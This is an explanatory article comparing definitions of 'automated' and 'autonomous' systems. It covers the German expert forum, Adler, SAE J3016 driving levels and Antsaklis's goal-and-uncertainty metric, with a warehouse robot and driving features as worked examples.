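# Automated or autonomous: how to tell which kind of system you have

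## What the distinction is and where it comes from

"Automated" and "autonomous" both describe machines that do a job without a person carrying out every step. Engineers, regulators and safety assessors sometimes use both words for the same machine, and they disagree about how the two differ. Some base the distinction on whether a person still controls the machine, others on whether people wrote down its behaviour or a computer worked it out from examples.

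A warehouse robot carries goods between the shelves and the packing tables. Nobody steers it, and it must brake when somebody is in its way. Its manufacturer may have written down the conditions under which it brakes, or may have trained software on recordings of people until the software triggered the brake at the right moments. A worker in the aisle could not tell the two versions apart. The definitions in use differ on whether both versions are autonomous, only the second is, or neither is.

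### Control loops, rules, causal models and training

The robot works in a cycle that engineers call a control loop. Sensors, such as a camera or a laser scanner, measure the surroundings. A computer turns the measurements into a command, and actuators (here the motors and the brake) carry it out. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats many times a second. A thermostat works the same way with one sensor and one switch. Almost every machine in this debate has a control loop, so having one does not distinguish automated machines from autonomous ones. The disagreement is about how the computer gets from measurement to command and whether a person takes part in that step.

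One way to do this is with a rule, a programmer's instruction to take a certain action under a certain condition. For example, a programmer could write that the robot drives to the charging station as soon as its remaining battery range is less than the distance to the station plus 50 metres. Anyone who can read the rule can say what the robot will do for any range and distance.

The rule needs a value for the remaining range, though, and no sensor measures that directly. The engineer has to work it out from an account of what drains the battery: a heavier load makes the motor draw more current, and more current empties the battery sooner. Such an account of what causes what is a causal model. As an equation it might read

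range = E / (a + b · m)

where E is the energy left in the battery, m the mass of the load, a the energy that the empty robot needs per metre, and b the extra energy per metre for each kilogram on board. With invented figures of 300 watt-hours left, 0.2 watt-hours per metre for the empty robot and 0.001 more for every kilogram, the robot can still drive 1,500 metres empty but only 500 metres with a load of 400 kilograms. A person understood the relationship first and then put it into the machine.

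In training, by contrast, engineers start with a function that has a very large number of adjustable values, or parameters. This is usually a neural network, in which layers of simple computing units pass numbers to one another. The engineers feed it an image from the warehouse, compare its output ("person" or "no person") with the correct answer, and have an algorithm shift the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with many thousands of images and then install the finished function, the learned model, in the robot. In another variant, the software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and the algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. People specify the behaviour indirectly, by choosing the examples or the score, without writing down what a person looks like from the height of a pallet.

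### The German expert forum's definition

Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum Autonome Systeme* (2017) calls a system autonomous only if it can independently reach a given goal, adapted to the situation, "without recourse either to human control or detailed programming". German writing on the subject has long used this definition. It comes from the final report of one of the High-Tech Forum's eight expert forums, which dealt with autonomous systems in factories, in road and rail traffic, in homes and in places hostile to people, such as the deep sea or a nuclear power plant under demolition. The High-Tech Forum was a body of 20 people from society, business and science that advised the federal government on its High-Tech Strategy from early 2015. The report gives the opinion of the expert forum, not necessarily that of the whole High-Tech Forum, and its definition is not binding.

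The forum distinguishes autonomous systems from three simpler kinds of machine. A remote-controlled system is steered by a person from a distance. An assistance system is deliberately switched on by a person, who can override it. An automated system carries out a predefined sequence of actions, but it can't change the sequence or, in the forum's words, "understand the consequences" of what it does. Automation comes in degrees, and a standard classification for vehicles already distinguished semi-automated, highly automated and fully automated systems. The more automated a system is, the less a person generally has to supervise it and the less often they have to take over. An autonomous system perceives its surroundings through sensors, forms a plan that suits the situation, and carries out the plan through its actuators.

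A warehouse robot that follows a painted line, waits thirty seconds at each packing table and then drives on would be automated in this scheme. If the robot receives only an order ("bring this pallet to table four") and finds its own way around a blocked aisle, it is much closer to what the forum meant by "autonomous".

The forum treats machine learning as an essential component of such systems because, without it, programming a sensible reaction to every conceivable situation would be virtually impossible. In the warehouse, a person may be crouching behind a crate, carrying a ladder, pushing a trolley that hides both legs, or lying on the floor after a fall, and each of these can occur in poor light or with half the body out of view. A programmer who tries to describe every case will miss some. The forum expected developers to do the laborious part of the learning beforehand, with real and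 simulated data, so that the trained system could interpret situations quickly in operation. New variations from the field would then be added to the system's knowledge base to improve later reactions.

Kagermann (2017) draws the same contrast in slides from June of that year, *Autonome Systeme in Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*. The slides describe automated systems as running a given sequence, so they are predictable but cannot adapt to unforeseen situations. In a neural network, according to the slides, the pattern of connections replaces the program, and learning from data replaces programming.

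The forum's argument is convincing for a task like recognising people, but weaker as a claim about every system that reaches a goal unaided. The long version of Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum Autonome Systeme* lists automatic planning among the building blocks of autonomous systems. A planning program contains a formal description of the world, its current state, the available actions and the goal. It simulates how things could develop and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Nobody has written out a reaction to each situation, yet nothing in the program need come from training. The forum even recommends formal planning over purely learned methods where safety and legal questions are at stake, because people can control its decisions at design time and analyse them afterwards. Wahlster (2018), in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Grundlage autonomer Systeme*, also holds that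 only AI methods make autonomous systems possible, but his list of these methods ranges from machine learning to action planning. "Without detailed programming" therefore covers more systems than "learned from data".

The forum's definitions also leave a gap at the automated end, where a system performs a fixed sequence. Plenty of ordinary control software hardly fits this description, because it contains thousands of branches and can change the order of its actions depending on what the sensors report. But it isn't autonomous either, because people programmed it in detail.

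### Adler's formulation

Rasmus Adler closes that gap in *Autonomous or merely highly automated* (2019), published by Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering. He was the institute's programme manager for autonomous systems and wrote the piece because people kept asking him for a definition. He draws the line by how people specified the system's behaviour. If they planned everything in advance, "no matter how complicated it may be", and programmed the planned causal relationships into the system, it is automated. If they did not really capture the causal relationships and used AI to tell the system only indirectly how to behave in a particular situation, it is autonomous. The length of the program no longer matters, so the battery rule above would stay on the automated side even if the programmer added ten thousand more rules of the same kind, while the network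 that learned to recognise people is on the autonomous side.

Adler offers this as a summary of a difference that several earlier web articles had pointed out, though readers often take it as his whole answer. His article uses two further criteria, knowledge and responsibility. Under his own programme's definition, a system is automated if "we know for sure" how it will behave in a specific situation, and autonomous if we are unsure. On his account, the move from automation to autonomy also shifts responsibility from people to the system, which then has to be dependable enough to run without a human monitor.

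Adler thinks the first two criteria are closely connected. He takes the forum's phrase "detailed programming" to refer to understanding, reasoning that whoever programs a system in detail will understand it. He finds the same idea in a 2018 report by Germany's Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, which describes autonomous systems as learning on their own and reacting to unforeseen events. The connection is plausible for a small program, but it is not true by definition. How well we can foresee a system's behaviour depends on how much we have tested and analysed it, as well as on how its developers specified it. The two criteria can therefore give different answers for the same robot.

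Adler of Fraunhofer IESE argues that autonomy generally requires networking, because good decisions in complex tasks usually need information from other systems. The warehouse robot is therefore no less autonomous if a ceiling camera warns it that somebody is about to step out from behind a shelf, although many newcomers are tempted to think that an autonomous machine must manage without outside help. Adler calls networked autonomous systems open and the others closed.

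### Two conditions and four kinds of machine

The forum's definition requires a system to work without human control and without detailed programming. A machine can meet either condition without meeting the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | People programmed the behaviour in detail | People did not program the behaviour in detail |
|---|---|---|
| **A person controls the function while it runs** | Remotely steered machine | Supervised driver-assistance system with a neural network |
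| **No person controls the function while it runs** | Driverless metro running on written rules | Robotaxi with learned driving |

Two of the cells are easy to classify. When an operator steers a demolition machine with a joystick and written code converts the joystick's position into motor currents, hardly anyone would call the machine autonomous. A driverless taxi that learned to drive through training meets both of the forum's conditions.

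The dispute is about the other two cells. The metro has no driver, and there may be nobody on board, but engineers have specified when the train accelerates, stops and opens its doors. In the driver-assistance system, a neural network may keep the car in its lane, but a person remains in charge. BASt's *User communication*, a guide for drivers from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, says that in assisted mode the driver must constantly monitor both the system and the surroundings, however much support the system gives. The driver would have the same duty if the system used written rules instead of a neural network.

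The forum's answer is strict. A system must meet both conditions to be autonomous, so neither mixed case qualifies. Others consider only one condition. The Texas Department of Transportation, in *What is CAV?*, calls a vehicle autonomous if it can drive itself to a destination without human intervention in some operating environments, and says that its concepts apply to rail as well as to cars. By that standard the metro is autonomous, regardless of who or what wrote its rules. *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Technical University of Munich, similarly grades a system's autonomy by how far the user's involvement in its operation shrinks, although it also discusses why learning matters in uncertain surroundings.

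Adler would call the metro automated. His verdict on the driver-assistance system is less clear. Taken alone, the sentence about indirect instruction would make it autonomous, because a network performs the task. But he starts from the premise that "autonomous" and "fully automated" both refer to something that happens without human direction, and says that a car that takes over certain driving tasks is strictly speaking only automated, or at best highly automated. The most consistent reading is that his distinction applies only to the machines in the lower row of the grid.

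*Autonomous systems*, a later glossary entry from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), gives a good reason not to define autonomy by human control alone. It points out that fire alarms and airbags have long acted without it. If that were enough to make a system autonomous, these simple devices would qualify. For bidt, the new element is that tasks have become so complex that developers can no longer explicitly program the behaviour for each situation. The entry also observes that whether to automate a task is, to begin with, a separate question from how to do it, with or without explicit programming. The rows and columns of the grid express the same separation.

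Still, neither condition is perfectly sharp. One of Hightech-Forum's ground rules is that people should be able to take back control at any time. But in the long version of its report, the forum says that a system acts truly autonomously only when there is no real return of control to the human. The two statements are compatible only if an emergency button that nobody presses does not count as human control, and the forum doesn't say whether it does.

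### Why the word has two meanings

*Industrial autonomous systems* (Müller, Müller and colleagues, 2021) examined about 200 publications and found no consensus on what an industrial autonomous system is. It traces the word "autonomous" to the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). The word first described the right of a person or a nation to decide its own affairs without outside interference. In the second half of the twentieth century, engineers began applying it to machines as a technical property.

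In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale for dividing work between people and computers. At the top level, the computer decides how to do the whole job, does it, and decides whether to inform the human. This was autonomy in what Müller and colleagues call the broad sense, meaning the absence of human intervention. Researchers in that tradition knew that some tasks are hard to program in advance, but they treated this as a second, independent dimension. They already had both axes of the grid, but used the word "autonomy" only for the first.

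Later writers found this too simple. The US Department of Defense doubted that the levels were useful, and other critics argued in 2013 that autonomy has many dimensions and includes a certain amount of intelligence. Definitions began to include solving tasks without a program for them, or deciding on incomplete information. The narrow sense of autonomy developed from these changes, and one of the five definitions that Müller and colleagues compare matches the German forum's almost word for word. The broad sense remained in use, however. The same survey quotes other researchers who state that an automation system "is autonomous but is usually not an intelligent system", which makes sense only under the older definition, not the forum's.

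The German forum also had some practical influence. In 2017 the federal research ministry set up Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of around 200 AI experts, at the suggestion of the forum and of acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, according to the platform's *Lernende Systeme in lebensfeindlichen Umgebungen*. But that influence does not settle how people use the word "autonomous", especially outside Germany, and an assessor who reads it in a data sheet cannot tell from the word alone which meaning the writer intended.

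The warehouse robot is a borderline case. Nobody steers or supervises its braking, so it belongs in the lower row of the grid, which settles the question for anyone who uses the broad sense. For the forum and for Adler, the answer depends on what determines when the robot brakes. It resembles the metro if it follows written conditions and the robotaxi if it uses a trained network.

An assessor can apply these disagreements to a real machine as four tests. The human-control test checks whether a person directs or supervises the function while it runs. The goal test covers who sets the goal and how much uncertainty the system can cope with in pursuing it. The specification test checks whether written rules or a learned model determine what the system does. The predictability test checks whether we know what the system will do in a given situation.

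## Picking out the function and checking who controls it

Before applying any of the four tests, an assessor has to decide what to test. The whole machine is usually too large a unit, because it does several jobs and people take part in each to a different degree. In the warehouse, a dispatcher may choose which pallet the robot fetches while nobody attends to its braking. The assessor can then give a single answer about whether anyone controls the braking, but not about whether the robot as a whole is autonomous.

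### One car, three answers

A car on a motorway may have one function that steers continuously to keep it in the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road. Its emergency brake does nothing for months and then stops the car when a collision is close. Its navigation software works out a route to a destination the driver has typed in.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the best-known classification of driving functions, and it treats these three differently. Engineers usually cite it by its number, J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers from the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. J3016 grades only the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and reacting to them, signalling, and planning manoeuvres, all in real time.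 The lane function performs part of this task for as long as it is on, so it is Level 1 on its own, or Level 2 if the system also regulates speed. The emergency brake gets no level because a momentary intervention doesn't change the driver's role. For the same reason, J3016 leaves out lane-keeping assistance that steps in only when the car is about to drift. Route choice lies outside the driving task. SAE International counts it as a strategic decision that belongs to the user, even where software does part of the work.

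A level therefore applies to the feature that is running, not to the car as a whole. In an example from J3016, one car offers cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4. When all of them are off, the driver is at Level 0. These features may share most of their hardware and software. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) applies the same rule to heavy vehicles.

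SAE International advises against the phrases "automated vehicle" and "autonomous vehicle" because they treat the vehicle, rather than the driving, as the thing being automated. The Bavarian institute bidt reaches the same conclusion from the meaning of the word. To automate something is to have a technical system do what people used to do by hand, so "automated" properly describes an activity, such as driving, braking or sorting parcels, and not an object such as a car. On this view, an "automated driving system" is a system for automated driving. Engineers will keep saying "automated system", which does little harm as long as the data sheet names the activity.

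A description of the function should also state how much it covers. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a system's level of autonomy from its scope, using two vacuum cleaners as an example. One crosses a room and avoids obstacles, while the other also schedules its cleaning so that it does not disturb the household. The second has greater scope but doesn't necessarily need less human help. Widening the scope can even lower the level of autonomy, because the manufacturer may add jobs that the machine can't do alone.

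The conditions in which a feature is meant to work, such as road types, weather, light, speed or a particular district, matter just as much. J3016 calls these conditions the operational design domain. At Levels 1 to 4, a feature's level is an incomplete description without its domain. For the warehouse robot, a usable entry would be something like "stops for people in the aisles, indoors, at up to two metres per second" (the speed is invented). The assessor can then ask who controls that function.

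### Whether a networked system can count as autonomous

Many functions rely on information from outside the machine. Some readers will want to rule these out as autonomous, because dictionaries often define "autonomous" as independent and self-sufficient. Under that definition, a driverless car would be autonomous only if it relied solely on its own sensors.

Adler rejected this demand in his article for Fraunhofer IESE. He argues that good decisions usually need information from other systems, and that a system can forecast a situation much more easily if the others communicate what they are about to do. His example is truck platooning, in which lorries follow one another very closely. This would be impossible without a network. He also describes groups of networked systems that serve a common goal. A robotaxi in such a group may take a slower route because the group's goals also include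 limiting emissions and keeping traffic flowing.

SAE International, by contrast, holds that a driving system that depends on communication or cooperation with outside entities for important functions should count as "cooperative rather than autonomous". It worries that the word "autonomous" hides this dependence from buyers and regulators.

Adler has the better argument for calling the robot autonomous, at least in the German forum's narrow sense. That sense has two conditions, which concern human control and detailed programming, and a radio message from a ceiling camera affects neither. If self-sufficiency were a third condition, a manufacturer could make an autonomous robot non-autonomous by adding a useful sensor, even though no person had taken over any of the robot's job. But SAE International is right that the robot's dependence on the camera needs to be recorded, because a safety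 assessor must know what the robot does when the link fails, whether or not it is called autonomous.

The answer also depends on whether a remote person is involved and what that person does. J3016 defines several such roles. A remote driver performs the driving task from a distance. A remote fallback-ready user waits to take over when the system asks. A remote assistant helps a driverless vehicle without becoming its driver. A feature that relies even occasionally on a remote person to take over when it can't continue is Level 3, not Level 4. Remote assistance is compatible with the highest levels and is becoming routine, so a vehicle described as "driverless" often has a staffed control room supporting it. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, published guidance in August 2026 on training remote assistants and testing their performance, and described their work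 as an important operational function for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles.

### Who starts, who watches, who can intervene, who must

Fisher and colleagues give the plainest form of the human-control test. They define a system as autonomous when it decides and acts for itself, without supervision or control by a person outside it. A robot that a person steers remotely fails this test, while one with a built-in control unit that decides its moves is at least semi-autonomous. They concede that the boundary is not sharp, because a robot may plan its own path to a place that a remote controller has chosen.

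Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale divides this transition into ten steps. Adler's summary for Fraunhofer IESE describes people gradually handing over decisions along the scale, and responsibility with them.

However, "control" is an ambiguous word to base a test on. SAE International strongly discourages using it to describe who does what, because it has different technical, legal and everyday meanings. An engineer's control loop has little to do with what a court means by "actual physical control" of a car, and "the driver does not have control" can sound as if no human has any authority over the car. The test is more reliable when the assessor splits it into four questions.

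Who starts a function is the weakest evidence of who controls it, because somebody switches on nearly every machine. For example, a fleet operator who starts a robotaxi's driving system in the morning does not control its driving at noon.

It matters more who watches the road. A driver using a Level 2 feature has to supervise it the whole time and keep looking for hazards, because the feature cannot recognise or respond to some events. At Level 3, the driver no longer has to do this and may attend to something else while the feature is on.

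The third question, who can intervene, often gets too much weight. At Levels 1 to 3, the system hands over control as soon as the user asks. At Level 4, it may delay doing so. J3016 gives the example of a car in a fast convoy with small gaps, where a person might be unable to drive safely, so the system may move the car out of the convoy before handing over. Some vehicles have no driver controls, though passengers may have an emergency lever. A person with a lever can intervene, but they are not supervising the machine if its safety doesn't depend on them pulling it.

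The remaining question, who must intervene, should usually decide the matter. If the designers rely on a person to step in, the function is under human control, even when that person has nothing to do for hours. Otherwise it runs without human control, even if there is an emergency button, a case the German forum left open.

### The SAE driving levels

The levels in J3016 are largely an answer to the last question, worked out for road vehicles.

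| Level | What the system does while it is on | What the person must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0: No driving automation** | Warns or intervenes briefly, if at all | Drive | Car with an emergency brake only |
| **1: Driver assistance** | Steers or regulates speed | Do the rest and supervise | Adaptive cruise control |
| **2: Partial driving automation** | Steers and regulates speed | Watch for hazards, supervise, take over at once when necessary | Motorway assistant |
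| **3: Conditional driving automation** | Performs the whole driving task under set conditions | Respond to a request to take over, or to an obvious failure | Traffic-jam feature |
| **4: High driving automation** | Performs the whole task under set conditions and brings the vehicle to a safe stop if it can't go on | Nothing | Robotaxi in one district |
| **5: Full driving automation** | As Level 4, wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could drive | Nothing | Car that goes to any address by road |

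A person controls the function at Levels 1 and 2, and nobody does at Levels 4 and 5. At Level 3, nobody needs to watch the feature, but somebody must be ready to take over, and the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover. That person must also react to an obvious fault that the system may not detect, such as a broken suspension part. Because the design still depends on a human response, a strict assessor should conclude that Level 3 is not free of human control. Fisher and colleagues call the corresponding level of their own scale "conditional autonomy", which is fair as long as readers notice the word "conditional".

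The levels describe roles, and a role does not change when somebody neglects it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person who must take over. Road tests can't establish a feature's level either. SAE International states that manufacturers assign levels according to the design intent, drawing on what they know from development and testing. An assessor therefore has to ask for the specification and the user instructions, and the classification depends heavily on the manufacturer's word. If a company declares a very capable feature to be Level 2, the driver still has a duty to watch, even if they rarely need to intervene.

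SAE International has not replaced the April 2021 edition of J3016, but a revision is under way. The 2021 edition clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). In September 2026, the British Standards Institution listed the technically equivalent ISO document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. The revision began on 8 August 2023, according to the project page of the German standards body DIN, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. A contract or safety document that specifies a level should also specify the edition.

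### Why SAE avoids the word "autonomous"

J3016 lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms, together with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". Robotics researchers had long used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and the authority to make decisions independently. Over time, people began applying it to the entire system rather than just the decision-making, and it came to mean the same as "automated". Some now reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some US state laws have used it for roughly Level 3 and above. SAE International also objects that autonomy means self-government in jurisprudence, while even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

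Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) repeat this reasoning in *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap, and agree that the disciplines have reached no consensus. They still keep "autonomous" because people use it, and define it for their own purposes. Both choices are workable, but SAE International's affects how safety documents should be read. J3016 applies "automation" to any technology that takes over part or all of the driving, so a robotaxi with a trained neural network counts as an "automated driving system". The term doesn't indicate whether people wrote down the behaviour, so an assessor who reads it in the forum's or Adler's sense would misunderstand it.

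### Airbags, fire alarms and driverless trains

The airbags and fire alarms that bidt uses as counterexamples would count as autonomous if human control were the only test. An airbag passes that test more clearly than a driverless car with a remote assistant, because nobody could step in during the fraction of a second it takes to inflate.

Defenders of the test can reply in two ways. The first is to accept the result and add a level for it. Fisher and colleagues do this with "low autonomy", a level for straightforward but non-trivial tasks that a system performs with no person ready to take over. They note that J3016 has no such level. This reply is consistent, but it counts almost anything with a sensor and a switch as autonomous. The second is to count only functions that take over a task for a sustained period, as J3016 does. This excludes airbags, because they intervene for a moment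 and leave the driver's role unchanged.

Driverless metros are not ruled out, because they drive all day, and a metro of the kind described earlier does so by following written rules. J3016 excludes vehicles that run only on rails, but it covers their closest equivalents on enclosed courses, the people movers and shuttles at airports. SAE International classes these as Level 4 and says they have existed "for many decades", so they long predate the trained networks in today's robotaxis.

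It also explains how such vehicles could reach Level 4 so early. They follow a fixed course, physical barriers keep everybody else out, and the course shields them from weather and outside events. A Level 3 feature that has to cope with mixed traffic and rain on an open road is much harder to build, despite its lower number. SAE International therefore insists that the numbers label different divisions of labour and do not rank technical sophistication.

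Engineers can remove the human from a function by making the machine more capable or by making its surroundings simpler. If a warehouse operator fences off an aisle, the robot inside does not need software that recognises people and may run unsupervised on a few rules. The human-control test gives the same result for this robot as for one that moves through a crowd, so telling them apart requires a further test.

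### The argument from accountability

Some people won't see that as a defect. Someone injured by a machine first wants to know who was in charge, and cares much less about how the software works. bidt argues that relatives of a person killed by an autonomous weapon will probably care little whether its developers used explicit programming or machine learning, but will often want to know who is responsible and whom they can hold to account. The institute applies the same point to road traffic, where hardly anyone objects to automation in principle.

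The argument is sound for the question it addresses. If someone had a duty to watch the system, an investigator can examine that person's conduct, whatever the software. Two fatal accidents with the same supervision arrangements should not lead to different inquiries merely because one car had a neural network.

The human-control test is less useful when nobody had a duty to watch. Investigators then look at the people who built the system and put it into service, and at their grounds for thinking it safe. For a driverless metro, those people can use the written rules to show what the train would do in the situation at issue. No such rule exists for a robotaxi with learned driving, so they need another kind of evidence. The human-control test helps investigators identify the right people but not what those people ought to have known, so it is a good place to start but isn't enough on its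 own.

### Supervised systems with unsupervised names

The most common mistake at this step is describing a function that someone must supervise as if it needed no supervision. SAE International dropped "self-driving" and similar terms partly because people misused them for Level 1 and Level 2 features. "Self-driving" may mean that there is no driver in the car, that the person in the driver's seat is not driving, or that a system performs some part of the driving. A seller can mean the last while the buyer assumes the first. "Unmanned" is also ambiguous, because people use it for any vehicle at Level 2 or above, and it doesn't distinguish a car with a remote driver from one with no driver anywhere.

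New rules in Europe increase the temptation. Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), an article on a Hungarian motoring site, reports that a United Nations meeting in Geneva in January 2026 allowed Level 2 systems to start certain manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or overtaking, without separate approval from the driver, and allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The industry calls this "Level 2++". It is still legally Level 2, and the driver bears the consequences if a manoeuvre the system started leads to a crash.

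J3016 rules out fractional and qualified levels, such as "Level 2++", because they make it unclear who has to do what. For the person in the driver's seat, the relevant difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is whether they may stop watching. They must keep watching at Level 2, even though "Level 2++" suggests a system most of the way to Level 3.

Vezess also reports a warning from road-safety researchers that drivers pay less attention the more a system does, and that it may be unrealistic to expect them to take over within a moment after a long spell of passive watching. Many drivers reportedly already overrate Level 2 systems and use their cars almost as if the cars drove themselves. The same article cites a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, that emergency braking works but adaptive cruise control combined with lane-keeping shows no significant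 safety gain. This account is second-hand and doesn't isolate the effect of product names, but it does describe how a wrong name could do damage, by giving drivers a reason to stop watching when the design depends on them to watch.

An assessor can guard against this by identifying the user's duties first, then naming the function to match. If the instructions require the user to supervise, the function's name should not imply otherwise, however rarely the user has to act.

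The opposite mistake occurs during development, when a company tests a future Level 4 feature on public roads with a trained driver behind the wheel and an observer concludes from the driver's presence that the feature is Level 2. SAE International regards this as incorrect because the level depends on the intended product. But the driver is still supervising the function during the test, and the safety of the drive depends on them. The file should record both the intended level and the driver's supervision, with the dates for which each arrangement applies.

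## Asking who sets the goal and how much uncertainty the system can handle

A robot in a fenced-off aisle and a robot that drives among packers may both run unsupervised, so the human-control test can't separate them. Control engineers distinguish them by listing what each machine has to achieve and what can vary or go wrong without stopping it. The longer these lists are, the more autonomous the machine is, regardless of how its computer turns measurements into commands.

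### Goals reached under uncertainty

*Autonomy and metrics of autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) gives the most careful version of this view. It defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals G, under a set of uncertainties U, if the system can reach every goal in G despite everything in U, with no outside help. The idea goes back to work that Panos Antsaklis, an electrical engineer at the University of Notre Dame, did in the 1980s on spacecraft that would operate without mission control.

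The goal of a car's cruise control is to keep a roughly constant speed. The uncertainties include the road's slope and surface, the wind, and conditions inside the car, such as a cold engine or worn parts. The list includes only uncertainties that affect the goal. A goal may include a probability, such as succeeding 95 per cent of the time.

On this account, calling a robot autonomous is incomplete without specifying its goals and the uncertainties it can handle, just as calling a design optimal is incomplete without specifying what it minimises and under which constraints. The same machine can be autonomous for one set of goals and uncertainties and not for another. A car that needs a driver may still contain several autonomous functions, which is another reason to classify functions instead of whole machines.

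Antsaklis needs the second list because engineers with perfect knowledge could program every command in advance, and the machine wouldn't have to measure anything. He compares an airport train, for which little varies except how passengers get on and off, with a car in a city, which has to deal with pedestrians, weather and other drivers even if it never leaves its lane.

### How the definition yields degrees

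If two systems reach the same goals and one of them does so under a larger set of uncertainties, that one is more autonomous. The same holds if it reaches more goals under the same uncertainties. Antsaklis turns this into a formula:

L = M_G × M_U

L is the level of autonomy. M_G measures the goals and should reflect their number, importance and complexity. M_U measures the uncertainties and should reflect their number, size and frequency.

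He tries the formula on SAE International's driving levels, with both scales running up to 10. The goal at every level is to drive as well as a person on any normal road, so M_G is always 10. Without measuring any cars, he sets M_U at 10 for Level 5 and 0.1 for Level 0, which gives L values of 100 and 1.

An assessor should therefore be wary of the numbers. Suppose one function scores 2 for goals and 5 for uncertainties, and another scores 3 for each. Multiplying the scores puts the first ahead, 10 to 9. If a colleague rates the second function's goals at 4, the second leads 12 to 10, although neither machine has changed. Antsaklis concedes that autonomy is not trivial to measure and that comparisons become harder when the goals differ. The ranking is secure only when one system can do everything the other can, under every condition the other can handle, and can also do something more.

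He also offers a second formula, L = M_G / M_I, where M_I measures how much outside intervention a system needs. It rests on the assumption that M_I and M_U are inversely proportional, so a system that needs little help must be handling a lot of uncertainty. That is reasonable when comparing two cars on the same road, but it fails for the robot in the fenced-off aisle, which needs no help because it faces almost no uncertainty. The second formula would give that robot a very high level of autonomy, so the first is safer to use.

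### A thermostat and the warehouse robot

Antsaklis uses two home thermostats to show that machines with the same goal can differ in how much intervention they need. The table also includes the warehouse robot, which is assumed to work well enough to share an aisle with people.

| Function | Goals | Uncertainties it can handle | When a person has to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple thermostat** | Keep residents comfortable with little energy | Weather, an open window, a room full of guests | Whenever residents leave, return or go to bed |
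| **Smart thermostat** | The same | The same, plus residents' comings and goings and their different needs at night | When a sensor misses somebody |
| **Warehouse robot** | Bring the pallet to the right table, hit nobody, keep enough charge | Heavy and light loads, an ageing battery, blocked aisles, people standing or walking in the way | When oil covers the floor or the camera fails |

The smart thermostat ranks above the simple one on any scale, because it has the same goal and a longer list of uncertainties. The robot is harder to compare with the thermostats because it can't heat a room. Most people would still rank it higher, because not hitting anyone matters more than comfort, and people's movements are less predictable than changes in indoor temperature. That ranking is a judgement about how much each goal and uncertainty matters, but the lists at least show which ones are being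 judged.

Both thermostats are autonomous to a low degree, each with respect to its own short lists, so neither is "merely automated". Anyone who needs a yes or no for a contract or an approval therefore has to choose a threshold, which Antsaklis doesn't supply.

### Uncertainties that nobody listed

The robot's list contains only what somebody thought of. Robin Murphy (2019), in *Automation and Autonomy*, the slides for a chapter of her robotics textbook, draws the line between automation and autonomy here. Automation relies on a closed-world assumption, that the designers know everything relevant in advance and can model all of it. Autonomy relies on an open-world assumption. The designers may have models, but they expect them to be partly wrong and can't predict where, so the machine has to sense what is happening and adapt.

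Her example of a closed world is a factory robot that repeats a fast, accurate movement while other equipment puts each part in the right position. The robot may need no external sensors because its surroundings are so orderly. Her example of an open world is a robot on Mars, where engineers can only estimate the conditions and the robot can't wait for instructions from Earth because of the signal delay.

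Murphy names three further contrasts. An automated machine executes a plan, while an autonomous one keeps generating new plans. An automated machine's actions are deterministic, while an autonomous system is too complex to model that way. Automated software works on raw signals, while autonomous software works on symbols and labels such as "door" or "person". A real machine can be automated in one respect and autonomous in another, and Murphy expects most designs to use elements of both approaches.

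The assumption about the world affects the hardware too. A robot built for a closed world may lack the space, the electrical power or a surface to mount the sensors it would need in an open one, so new software alone won't make it autonomous. The assumption also affects how the robot fails. If somebody leaves the gate to the fenced-off aisle open, the robot inside will carry on as designed, in conditions its designers had ruled out. Murphy calls it a functional failure when a robot does what people programmed it to do but not what they intended. An assessor can look for such failures early by asking the designers what they assumed would never happen and who makes sure it doesn't.

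### Why Antsaklis leaves out the means

Antsaklis's definition deliberately omits sensors, learning and every other technique. These may justify calling a system smart or intelligent, but for him "autonomy is the goal and intelligent means is one way to achieve it". A controller that people wrote line by line can therefore be highly autonomous. Aircraft autopilots, which first appeared in 1912, hold direction, speed and altitude through gusts and air pockets thousands of times a day. Adaptive controllers retune themselves when the machine they control changes, for instance when its load grows. This gives them more autonomy than controllers with fixed settings, even if engineers wrote the retuning method as equations.

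This is the most direct objection to the specification test. Two warehouse robots might reach the same goals under the same uncertainties, one using written rules and the other a trained network. Adler would call the first automated and the second autonomous, while Antsaklis would give both the same level. A warehouse manager deciding where to use them would have good reason to agree with Antsaklis.

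Defenders of the specification test can reply that this pair of robots rarely exists. As the German expert forum and bidt argue, nobody can write the rules once situations vary enough, so the capable robot will almost always be the trained one. If an engineer distinguishes 10 postures, 20 things a person might be carrying, 5 kinds of light, 10 ways of being half hidden and 12 viewing directions, there are 120,000 combinations for just one person.

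Training becomes necessary when situations vary in a way that no one knows how to summarise, not simply when there are many of them, so the reply holds only for that kind of variety. The battery equation covers infinitely many combinations of load and charge in a single line, and an autopilot's equations cover gusts of every strength. Engineers could write these equations because they understood how the quantities depend on one another. Nobody has found a comparable equation for identifying a person from the brightness of a camera's pixels.

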